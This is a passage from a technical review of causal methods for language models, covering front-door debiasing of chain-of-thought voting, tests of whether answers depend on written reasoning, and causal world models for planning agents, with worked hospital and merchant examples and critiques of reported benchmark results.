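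A single report gives the operator no idea of how far to trust it. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore also generate a set of reports, each from a new draw of the inferred noise. A program keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it differs enough from those already in the set, and stops once the best score passes a threshold. The guarantee comes from how the program chooses these thresholds. It tries many settings on past cases with known answers, and counts a failure whenever the set contains no acceptable report. For N failures in n cases and a tolerated failure rate ε, it computes

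p = Σ_{k=0}^{N} C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^{n−k}

The p-value, p, is the probability of so few failures if the true failure rate were the tolerance ε. With no failures in 50 cases and a tolerance of 10%, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The program accepts only settings with a very small p, after correcting for the number of settings it tried. If none passes, it gives no answer. The user picks δ, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen setting fails in at most a fraction ε of cases.

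In the tests, the failure rate stayed close to the chosen tolerance, and the program generated fewer unnecessary reports than it would have with a fixed number of attempts. But the guarantee holds only on average, over cases like those used for calibration. It does not identify which report in a set is correct, and in these experiments a language model decided which reports were acceptable. Calibration also needs true counterfactual reports, which the operator of a live network cannot collect because nobody can rerun last week's traffic under another instruction. These reports would have to come from a simulator, and the guarantee would then apply to the simulator's network.

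## Removing bias with a causal graph of the prompt and the answer

Some methods assume an unobservable variable, a bias from the training data that links certain words to certain answers. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents this bias as U in a causal graph with the prompt X, the chain of thought R and the answer A. The graph's arrows are X → R → A, U → X and U → A. The method aims to estimate P(A | do(X)), the effect of the prompt on the answer without the association that U creates between them.

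Back-door adjustment would require the values of U. The front-door formula instead requires a mediator, and Zhang and colleagues use the chain of thought as that mediator. *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (2022) had earlier applied the formula to a model that writes plans, with the prompt as the mediator between the task and the next step.

### The front-door criterion

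R satisfies the front-door criterion for X and A under three conditions:

1. R lies on every directed path from X to A, so X affects A only through R.
2. No back-door path from X to R is open.
3. X blocks every back-door path from R to A.

The formula follows in three steps:

- By condition 2, setting X changes R exactly as observing X would suggest, so P(r | do(x)) = P(r | x).
- By condition 3, adjusting for X gives the effect of R on A: P(a | do(r)) = Σ_x′ P(a | r, x′) P(x′).
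- By condition 1, these two effects together make up the whole effect of X:

P(a | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) Σ_x′ P(a | r, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum runs over every value x′ that X can take, not just the value x in question. To see why, suppose that the hospital never recorded severity, and that the treatment works only by raising a hormone. Half of the patients take the treatment. The hormone is high in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones. These are the recovery rates:

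| | High hormone | Low hormone |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 68% | 48% |
| Untreated | 92% | 72% |

Averaging each column over treated and untreated patients gives a recovery rate of 80% for a high hormone level and 60% for a low one. If everyone took the treatment, 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75% would recover, and if nobody did, 65% would. The effect is +0.10, although the raw recovery rates are 63% with treatment and 77% without it. Using only the treated row would give 0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 48% = 63%, which is the raw rate for treated patients.

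### Causal Prompting step by step

Causal Prompting adds a second stage to self-consistency, which is a vote over several chains of thought:

1. The language model writes 40 chains of thought for the question.
2. A smaller network turns each into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts them into eight groups. The text nearest the centre of each group represents it.
3. For each representative, the program searches the training set for similar faulty reasoning. It puts one to three of these examples in a new prompt, each with a corrected version.
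4. The model receives this prompt with the representative text and answers ten times.
5. The program weights each answer by the size of its group and picks the answer with the highest total.

| Term in the formula | Estimate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| P(r given x) | Share of the 40 texts in a group | One text stands for its whole group |
| Σ_x′ P(a given r, x′) P(x′) | Share of the ten answers that equal a | A few similar examples replace an average over all prompts |
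| Σ_r | Weighted vote over eight groups | Eight texts replace all possible reasoning |

The approximation of the inner sum is the most serious. The formula averages over prompts according to how common they are, but the program keeps the question fixed and picks unusual examples that resemble the current mistake. Random examples would be closer to the formula, but they lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 88.0% to 86.1% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 53.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that similar examples estimate the causal effect better, but it seems more likely that a model corrects a mistake more easily after seeing a similar one corrected.

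In one example from Causal Prompting, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000, which should gain 2.5% in a month, or electronics for $8,000, which should gain 1.2%. The highest possible profit is $125. Of Llama 3's 40 texts, 19 ended with $96 and 18 with $125, so self-consistency chose the wrong answer, $96. Causal Prompting gave $125 a weight of 0.755 and $96 a weight of 0.1725.

The method made this correction because its clustering produced a bad estimate of P(r | x). Six of the eight representatives ended with $125, and their groups contained 33 of the 40 texts. At least 12 of those 33 texts had ended with $96, but the program counted them towards a representative that ended with $125. The second stage did not change the majority answer of any representative.

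### What ACPS changes

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the procedure. Its method, ACPS, replaces full chains of thought with brief notes in symbols and keywords. It samples nine of these notes, sorts them into four groups and asks for three answers per group, so the final vote is over 12 answers instead of 80.

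ACPS also handles questions that come with outside information, such as passages from Wikipedia. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) had pointed out that the chain of thought may then fail the front-door criterion. If the information E influences both the question Q and the reasoning R, the back-door path Q ← E → R is open. The conditional front-door criterion allows this if E blocks the path, and if Q and E together block every back-door path from R to A. The formula becomes:

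P(a | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_r P(r | q, e) Σ_q′ P(a | r, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

A small classifier chooses between the two formulas. It assigns the standard formula to arithmetic questions and the conditional formula to questions that combine several pieces of information. Li and colleagues took this classifier unchanged from earlier work, where it chose a style of notes, so it cannot test which causal graph is right.

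They then make a simplification that undoes the correction. Because the question is fixed, they treat Q as a constant and drop the sum over q′. With the passages also fixed, the remaining expression, Σ_r P(r | q, e) P(a | r, q, e), equals P(a | q, e), the ordinary probability of the answer given the question and passages. Self-consistency estimates this same probability by counting votes. Dropping the sum over q′ is the same mistake as using only the treated row in the hospital's table. If ACPS beats self-consistency, the gain must come from the notes, the grouping or the examples.

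### Results against plain voting

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and of exact matches on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. The 2025 rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the 2026 rows come from Li and colleagues.

| Test and model | Self-consistency | Causal Prompting | ACPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B (2025) | 82.4 | 88.0 | – |
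| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 30.8 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 (2025) | 80.2 | 85.4 | – |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 (2026) | 62.0 | 84.2 | 81.5 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B (2025) | 52.7 | 58.5 | – |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B (2026) | 40.9 | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 (2025) | 41.6 | 58.2 | – |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 (2026) | 54.7 | 57.1 | 61.3 |

Causal Prompting beat self-consistency on all seven datasets in the 2025 tests, by about 3 to 7 points with Llama 3. It generates more text, but Zhang and colleagues report that it stayed ahead when both methods generated the same amount, because adding votes eventually stopped improving self-consistency.

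Some of this lead probably comes from tuning. The second stage runs only if the most common answer's share of the first votes is below a threshold, and the published scores use the best threshold for each model and dataset. The datasets had only training and test parts, so Zhang and colleagues may well have chosen the thresholds on the test questions. On the language tasks, running the second stage for every question clearly lowered Llama 3's scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the paired examples, which usually have opposite labels and can lead the model to reverse a correct answer.

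The best evidence that the method reduces bias comes from altered test questions. One task is to judge the opinion of a single feature in a laptop review, and some altered versions add opposite opinions about other features. On the altered reviews, Llama 3 scored 78.7% with the method and 73.5% with self-consistency. On the originals, it scored slightly lower with the method, at 79.8% compared with 80.6%. The examples in the prompts came only from unaltered data.

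The ACPS results are harder to trust because the self-consistency baseline is weak. Llama 3.1 scored 30.8% on GSM8K with self-consistency voting and 38.1% with a single chain of thought, although voting normally helps. The slightly older Llama 3 had reached 82.4% with plain voting in the 2025 tests, more than Llama 3.1 reached with ACPS. However, ACPS scored higher than the other methods when Li and colleagues shuffled the passages in HotpotQA. With GPT-3.5, it scored 60.2%, against 52.0% for self-consistency and 51.3% for Causal Prompting.

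### Does all of the effect pass through the reasoning?

Both methods assume that the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but nothing in an ordinary language model enforces this. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that a model's answer need not follow from its chain of thought, using them to motivate their hidden variable. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the front-door formula would always give zero for the prompt's effect on the answer.

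Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for the effect inside the network. They ran each model with and without a chain of thought. Then they overwrote the internal states at the positions of the reasoning with states from the run without it, and measured the drop D_R in the log-probability of a reference answer. As a control, they overwrote the same number of random positions outside the reasoning, which gave a drop D_C. Their index is

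(D_R − D_C) / (D_R + D_C)

with a floor of zero. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give 0.5. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the averages over layers for 11 models ranged from 0 to 0.12. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, scored 0.082, compared with 0.007 for the much larger Phi-4.

The models may have used their reasoning despite these low values. A model may read the text in an early layer and copy the information to other positions, and overwriting the original positions in later layers would then change nothing. But even a high value would not satisfy the criterion, which allows no direct effect.

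Other researchers edit the text and see whether the answer changes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* tested GPT-3.5 on six tasks and found the required chain on only two, GSM8K and a set of logic problems. On long addition problems, corrupting the reasoning had little effect, but when the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and added a wrong suggestion to the instruction, accuracy fell from 78% to 23%. This direct effect of the prompt on the answer is the kind of bias that the front-door methods are meant to remove.

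On GSM8K, corrupted reasoning cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, but a newer experiment on the same benchmark points the other way. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Accuracy before the change | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
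|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K, 94.5% of the continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu conclude that models depend on their written steps mainly when a task is hard for them. But the continuations contained new reasoning, so a model could ignore the faulty step and still rely on what it wrote afterwards.

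The two GSM8K results may differ because the researchers changed different things. The GPT-3.5 experiment replaced numbers throughout the reasoning, possibly including the result. If the result was changed, a model that only copies the last line would answer differently even though it doesn't use the argument. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model answered 82% of commonsense questions correctly when given an intact chain of thought. It answered 83% correctly when the second-to-last step was corrupted, but only 10% when the chain ended with a conflicting answer.

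Causal Prompting assumes that the problem affects the answer only through the reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) measures any direct effect by changing the problem while keeping the reasoning fixed. Causal Prompting could include this test for each task and drop its causal claim where the direct effect is large.

### Does the bias leave the reasoning alone?

The front-door criterion also fails if the bias U affects the reasoning R. An arrow U → R would open the paths X ← U → R and R ← U → A, and adjusting for the prompt X would not block the second path. Zhang and colleagues leave this arrow out "to simplify", and Li and colleagues also assume a single hidden confounder that affects only the query and the answer. *FACT-E* (2026), which evaluates chains of thought, instead treats the reasoning as depending on the model's internal knowledge.

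Zhang and colleagues admit that they cannot guarantee unbiased reasoning. Their strongest defense is that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only when they derive the answer. They also argue that sampling varied texts keeps one biased line of reasoning from dominating, and that the corrected examples fix some of the remaining errors.

Their own example weakens the first part of this reply. In the merchant problem, the faulty texts contain correct calculations of both profits, followed by the claim that the merchant should choose the option with the higher future value. That mistake comes late, but it is part of the written reasoning. Having varied texts doesn't solve the problem either. If a bias causes 60% of the texts to end with the electronics as the answer, the electronics will also get 60% of the vote when the group sizes are accurate.

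### Is the prompt confounded when the model runs?

A finished model's biases do not determine the words a user types into it, although the graph has an arrow from the bias to the prompt. The training data cannot confound the prompt and the answer either, because the data are constant, as in Bynum and Cho's records from a single model. Typing the question is therefore already an intervention, and P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X), which anyone can estimate by running the model repeatedly.

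Records of how people use models can be confounded. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. The reader's taste affects both the choice of model and the rating. Once the input and the model are fixed, the reader's taste does not affect the summary, because the output of a model without memory depends only on its input and its own randomness. This no longer holds in a long conversation, where the user's later messages react to earlier answers.

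Zhang and colleagues are concerned with bias that comes from confounding in the training texts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world would have produced that text. Suppose that reviewers who call a laptop "cheap" usually dislike it for other reasons. A model trained on their reviews may answer "negative" whenever it sees the word. In the trained model, the word does cause the answer, so even a perfect estimate of P(A | do(X)) would preserve the bias.

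The graph could still be read causally if it described the training texts, with the model supplying the conditional probabilities. X, R and A would then be the question, reasoning and answer in a document, and U would be something about its writer. This reading requires writers' opinions to influence their answers but not their reasoning, which is hard to believe.

The merchant problem shows the difference between a better answer and an estimated effect. Llama 3 answered the prompt 40 times, giving $96 in 47.5% of cases and $125 in 45%. Those frequencies directly estimate the prompt's effect on the answer. Causal Prompting gives the two answers weights of 17% and 76%, which are far from the frequencies but more useful because they favour the correct answer, $125. Benchmark accuracy can show that the method works on a given set of questions. But without a valid identification, the front-door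 formula gives no reason to expect the same improvement on a new task, so a user would have to compare the method with plain voting on that task, using equal compute.

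## Causal models of the environment for planning agents

A planning agent has to predict the effects of its actions. Its world model usually learns these from trajectories, which are records of past states, actions and results. The people or programs that chose those past actions may have had information that the records leave out. If so, the world model can describe the past accurately and still mispredict the effects of the agent's own actions.

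### A hidden reason for past actions

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity and asked an agent to choose treatments. A world model fitted to the records would predict the raw recovery rates, 58% with the treatment and 72% without it. The agent would therefore withhold the treatment from everyone, expecting 720 recoveries per 1,000 patients but getting 600.

Song and Cai (2027) study this problem in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, which looks at agents that work with several modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. The shop's records may show that shipments regularly follow payment updates, perhaps because staff updated payments only after checking that the item was in stock. An agent relying on these records would wrongly expect an out-of-stock item to ship once it updated the payment.

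*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) points out that a world model that takes the action as an input can still learn spurious correlations if it trains only on passive observations. But Madapathi (2026) explains in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that observing an action and taking it lead to the same prediction if the model's input includes the full state and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. If the records included severity, an ordinary world model with enough data could learn the right recovery rate for each kind of patient.

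### The size of the error

Song and Cai derive a lower limit on the error for linear systems. Let γ be the strength of the hidden factor and V its pattern of influence on the outcome. Let μ_shift be the difference between the factor's average value when the agent sets the action and its average when somebody merely observes the same action. Even the best predictor fitted to observations is then off by γVμ_shift, so its mean squared error on the agent's own actions satisfies

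R_int ≥ γ² ‖V μ_shift‖²

In the hospital, severe illness lowers the probability of recovery by 0.4. Of the treated patients in the records, 80% were severely ill, compared with 50% of all patients, a difference of 0.3. The prediction for treatment is therefore the raw rate of 0.58 instead of the true 0.70, an error of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The squared error is the sum of the randomness in who recovers, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the squared bias, 0.12² = 0.0144. Adding more records of the same kind would not reduce either part.

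The model underrates treatment and overrates withholding it, each by 12 percentage points. This bias is small compared with the randomness, but it reverses the agent's decision. A world model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it ranks actions correctly.

The error also spreads to later variables along causal paths. If recovery has a total effect T on a later variable, the prediction for that variable is off by T × 0.12. A strong effect therefore amplifies the error and a weak one reduces it, while paths with opposite signs can cancel it.

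Song and Cai checked this in a simulated system with a hidden factor. As they raised γ from 0 to 1, the squared error of a model fitted to past sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true graph stayed at 0.040. The gap between the two errors also grew when the models predicted further ahead, and it halved when the recorded action carried more information about the hidden factor. Longer chains of modules had a less regular effect, with gaps of 3.39 for one link, 3.31 for six and 4.24 for eight.

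### CausalCompose

Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, builds a causal graph of the modules and uses it to guide a language model's actions. It has four stages:

1. Gather evidence. Each module records its actions, its changes of state and the events it sends to other modules. It shares only short summaries of what somebody did, what changed elsewhere and how much later.
2. Validate edges. The program draws an arrow from payment to shipping if changes in shipping follow actions in payment, with a consistent direction and delay.
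3. Combine mechanisms. Each module keeps its own model of how it responds. The program passes the predicted effect of an action along the arrows from one module to the next.
4. Act and compare. The language model proposes an action. The program checks its prerequisites, predicts its effects, and asks for a revision if a prerequisite is missing or the effects conflict. After the action, it compares the result with the prediction and feeds the difference into the next decision.

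The first stage treats every executed action as an intervention. This is reasonable if the agent chose the action using only recorded information. But if the evidence came from staff who checked the stock first, shipments would follow payments with a regular delay, and the program could draw the same false arrow that misled the ordinary world model.

### How many trials an arrow needs

Song and Cai calculate how much evidence CausalCompose needs to find every true arrow. Let q be the probability that a trial includes the necessary action, and r the probability that the program then detects the response. For a graph with |E| true arrows, the probability of missing any of them is at most δ if each arrow gets

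N ≥ ln(|E|/δ) / (q r)

independent trials. With 10 arrows, δ = 0.05, q = 0.5 and r = 0.4, this is ln(200)/0.2 = 26.5, so each arrow needs 27 trials. The formula is slightly cautious. Each trial reveals a given arrow with probability 0.2, so all 27 miss it with probability 0.8^27, or about 0.0024. The probability of missing at least one of the ten is then at most 0.024.

The bound covers missed arrows but not false ones. The rule behind it keeps an arrow after a single detected response. If two unconnected modules produce a matching response by coincidence in 5% of trials, the probability of at least one coincidence in 27 trials is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%. More trials would make the false arrow more likely, unless the program also required the response to recur. A false arrow could lead the program to block a useful action because of a nonexistent prerequisite.

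The tests suggest that false arrows were rare. In one experiment, the program processed 140 traces for less than five cents and recovered the graph with an F1 of 1.000, so no arrow was false or missing.

Even a complete graph does not guarantee better predictions, because the mechanisms contain errors. The proof requires the squared bias that the graph removes to exceed the squared error that the mechanisms propagate through it. In the hospital example, the guarantee would not hold for a causal model whose estimates were typically off by 12 percentage points.

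### Results with language-model agents

Song and Cai tested CausalCompose on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and on tau-bench, where an agent uses a company's tools to help customers of a shop or an airline. The "sequence model" is a prompt that has the language model predict from past trajectories without a causal graph. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Method | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
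|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Correlations between modules | 35.07 | 43.94 | 21.86 |
| Causal model without intervention | – | 23.81 | 13.66 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose came first in all three environments, but the sequence model is a weak baseline. On ALFWorld and retail, the agent did better with no world model than with the sequence model. CausalCompose beat having no world model by 8 points on ALFWorld, 17 on retail and 21 on airline.

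These results have no confidence intervals, and Song and Cai advise readers to treat such comparisons as diagnostic rather than as precise rankings. With ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 6 points if the runs were independent, so the 8-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 12-point lead over the sequence model is about twice the standard error. Unlike all the other ALFWorld scores, 49.55% does not correspond to a whole number of the 134 tasks, so it may be an average over several runs.

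The tau-bench tests were probably much smaller. Many of the scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 tasks in each domain. If so, CausalCompose's lead over the true graph on retail is half a task.

On ALFWorld, the agent completed just one more task with the true causal graph than with no world model. On airline, it did worse with the true graph than with the sequence model. If a lack of causal knowledge were the main obstacle, the true graph should have produced the best results. Song and Cai conclude that an agent may have the right graph and still fail to use it when choosing an action.

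The causal model without intervention did even worse, scoring below the agent with no world model on both retail and airline. On retail it scored 14 points lower, or about three tasks if there were 21. A graph that does not guide the agent's decisions may only add text for the agent to read.

The most striking result came from highlighting the current goal in the prompt. In a separate test on tau-bench, this raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with a graph that the program had discovered, without changing either graph. Song and Cai give no result for highlighting the goal without any graph, so the highlighting might have helped just as much on its own. In what appears to be an earlier version of the method, removing the "constraint verb" from the prompt also lowered the score on airline from 38.57% to 27.81%.

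These experiments therefore do not test the theory about hidden factors. They do not show that a hidden factor influenced past actions in ALFWorld or tau-bench, and the gains could equally come from checking prerequisites and reminding the agent of its goal.

### Learning the variables from images

CausalCompose starts with modules that someone has already separated. But a robot with a camera receives only pixels, and must identify the variables before it can build a causal graph of them. Causal representation learning methods are designed to recover such variables from raw observations.

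*Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) combines this with a language model. The system trains on image sequences and descriptions of the actions between images, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, and a second transforms the list so that different numbers represent different causal variables. This separation relies on an assumption from BISCUIT, an earlier method, that at each step an action either affects a variable or does not, and that each variable has its own pattern of responses. A small set of labelled images then links the numbers to named variables, such as the position of the blue car.

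To plan, Llama 3 8B proposes actions in words, the causal model predicts the next state, and a simple program describes that state in words for Llama to evaluate. A search repeats these steps for several sequences of actions. In the baseline, Llama also predicts the states, with two worked examples in its prompt.

The first environment is a grid with cars, obstacles and traffic lights, where cars move by themselves when their light is green. The second is a simulated kitchen that changes only when the agent acts. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were correct and the percentage of goals reached.

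| Test | With the causal model | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: predict 1 step | 95.4 | 39.1 |
| Grid: predict 8 steps | 75.8 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen: predict 1 step | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| Kitchen: predict 4 steps | 63.0 | 11.0 |
| Grid: reach a goal within 2 steps | 95 | 20 |
| Grid: reach a goal within 8 steps | 42 | 6 |
| Kitchen: reach a goal within 4 steps | 44 | 11 |

The causal model did worse than Llama on one kind of action, picking up objects in the kitchen, where it predicted the result correctly 43.1% of the time compared with Llama's 69.2%. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest this is because their model treats an object's three coordinates as independent, although they change together.

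The comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from causal structure, because the causal model was trained on about a million images from the grid, while Llama was given two examples. An ordinary world model trained on the same images might have done just as well. The actions in the training data were chosen at random from the valid ones, so no hidden factor influenced the choice, and by Madapathi's argument an ordinary model could have learned the right predictions. The method also needs a lot of data. With 1.5% of the images, the learned variables accounted for only 60% of the variation in the true ones, compared with 99% for the full set.

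### Causal and ordinary models on the same data

Madapathi compared a causal world model with three ordinary ones in simulated systems, without a language model. He generated seven random SCMs with 10 or 20 variables and trained all four models on the same records. A planner used each model to simulate possible actions three steps ahead and rejected those that looked unsafe.

The table shows how often the planner still chose unsafe actions. A planner that knows the true system would score 0, and one that assumes its actions change nothing would score 1. In training, each action set a single variable, so actions that set two variables were new to every model.

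| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best ordinary model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, using learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model's lead in the first column is within the noise, but its lead on new combinations of actions is clearer. It had learned a separate mechanism for each variable, so it could combine two interventions that it had only seen separately. For the ordinary models in the second row, the planner overwrote the variables that an action sets, so the models had to predict only the later effects. This simple correction removed much of their disadvantage.

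The causal model did badly when it had to learn its own variables. It applied an action on the third variable to the third number in its learned list, although nothing in its training made the two correspond. Gkountouras and colleagues try to prevent this mismatch with BISCUIT's assumptions and the labelled images. The simulated systems suited the causal model unusually well because their mechanisms had the same form as its own.

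An earlier version of Madapathi's paper reported that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. He withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned a graph with no arrows. The true graph had only eight arrows, and the learned graph was missing all of them, though a difference of eight had looked like a good result. The test also required no knowledge of indirect effects, because every action set the relevant variable directly.

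### A graph of another player's choices

*CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal graph to correct a language model's choices in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. Small models often attempt impossible actions, such as putting an onion in the pot before picking one up.

The graph comes from 200,000 steps of play by MEP, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its arrows run from the current state and the previous action to the next action. In one kitchen, "the pot is finished" has an arrow of weight 0.9 to "fill a dish with soup" and one of weight 0.2 to "put an onion in the pot". The causal score p_c of an action is the sum of the weights from everything that is currently true. The program combines it with the language model's own probability p_a:

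p_f = γ p_a + (1 − γ) p_c

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, usually 0.5, and is unrelated to the γ in the error bound. Suppose the soup is ready, and the language model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the onion and 0.4 to the dish. Counting only the two arrows above, the combined scores are 0.40 for the onion and 0.65 for the dish. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 44% and 56%, so the dish becomes the more likely choice. If the language model proposes no legal action, the program picks the one with the highest causal score.

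Nguyen and colleagues tested four language models in five kitchens, each with several partners. The average score rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. These are the scores for Llama-70B, where each delivered soup earns 20 points:

| Kitchen | Without CausalPlan | With CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 144.0 | 178.7 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 248.0 | 266.7 |
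| Coordination Ring | 125.3 | 157.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Counter Circuit | 89.3 | 112.0 |

Part of the gain may come from CausalPlan's use of two prompts, one to analyse the scene and another to choose an action, whereas the original system used a single prompt. In Cramped Room, Llama-8B scored 110.7 with one prompt, 121.3 with two, 141.3 with two prompts and the reweighting, and 150.7 with the full method. The reweighting therefore improved the two-prompt score by 16%. Nguyen and colleagues report this improvement as 27%, which matches the gain over the one-prompt version instead.

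The arrows also differ from those in a world model because they describe how MEP chose its actions, not what the actions do to the kitchen. With MEP's data, the arrow from picking up an onion to putting it in the pot had a weight of 0.6. It disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues collected the data in the same kitchen with Llama-8B instead. Llama-8B's average score with this second graph was 125.3, hardly more than with two prompts and no graph.

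CausalPlan therefore works more like advice from a better player than like a prediction of consequences. The advice can still be useful, as Llama-70B with CausalPlan outscored MEP in three of the five kitchens. But the agent cannot use the graph to predict the result of an action that MEP never tried. The method also assumes no hidden confounders, so if MEP reacted to something missing from the recorded features, the graph could show the wrong cause for MEP's choice.

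### Correcting the graph after acting

An agent can check its causal model each time it acts. CausalCompose uses the difference between the predicted and observed states as new evidence about the arrows in its causal graph. Song and Cai report that immediate feedback raised the success rate from 45% to 55% in one test. *Causal Reflection with Language Models* (Aryan and Liu) proposes a similar step in which a mismatch prompts the agent to form new causal hypotheses and revise its model. *Causal-Aware Large Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that updates its causal model from feedback while it learns 22 tasks in the game Crafter.

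A mismatch between prediction and observation can have several causes. If an order fails to ship after a payment, the arrow from payment to shipping may be false, the shipping module's mechanism may be inaccurate, or the order may have been an exception. Observing more orders of the same kind may not distinguish these explanations, so the agent may need to run an experiment.

Bazgir and colleagues describe an agent called ADAM that runs such experiments in the game Minecraft. A language model first reads records of which items an action used up and produced, and predicts which items the action requires. ADAM then removes one item and tries the action again. If the action still works, the item was not necessary, and ADAM deletes the arrow.

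A failed attempt in Minecraft does little harm. The hospital's agent, however, could test its belief that patients do better without treatment only by withholding treatment from some of them. If the belief were wrong, the agent could correct it only after some patients had failed to recover for lack of treatment.
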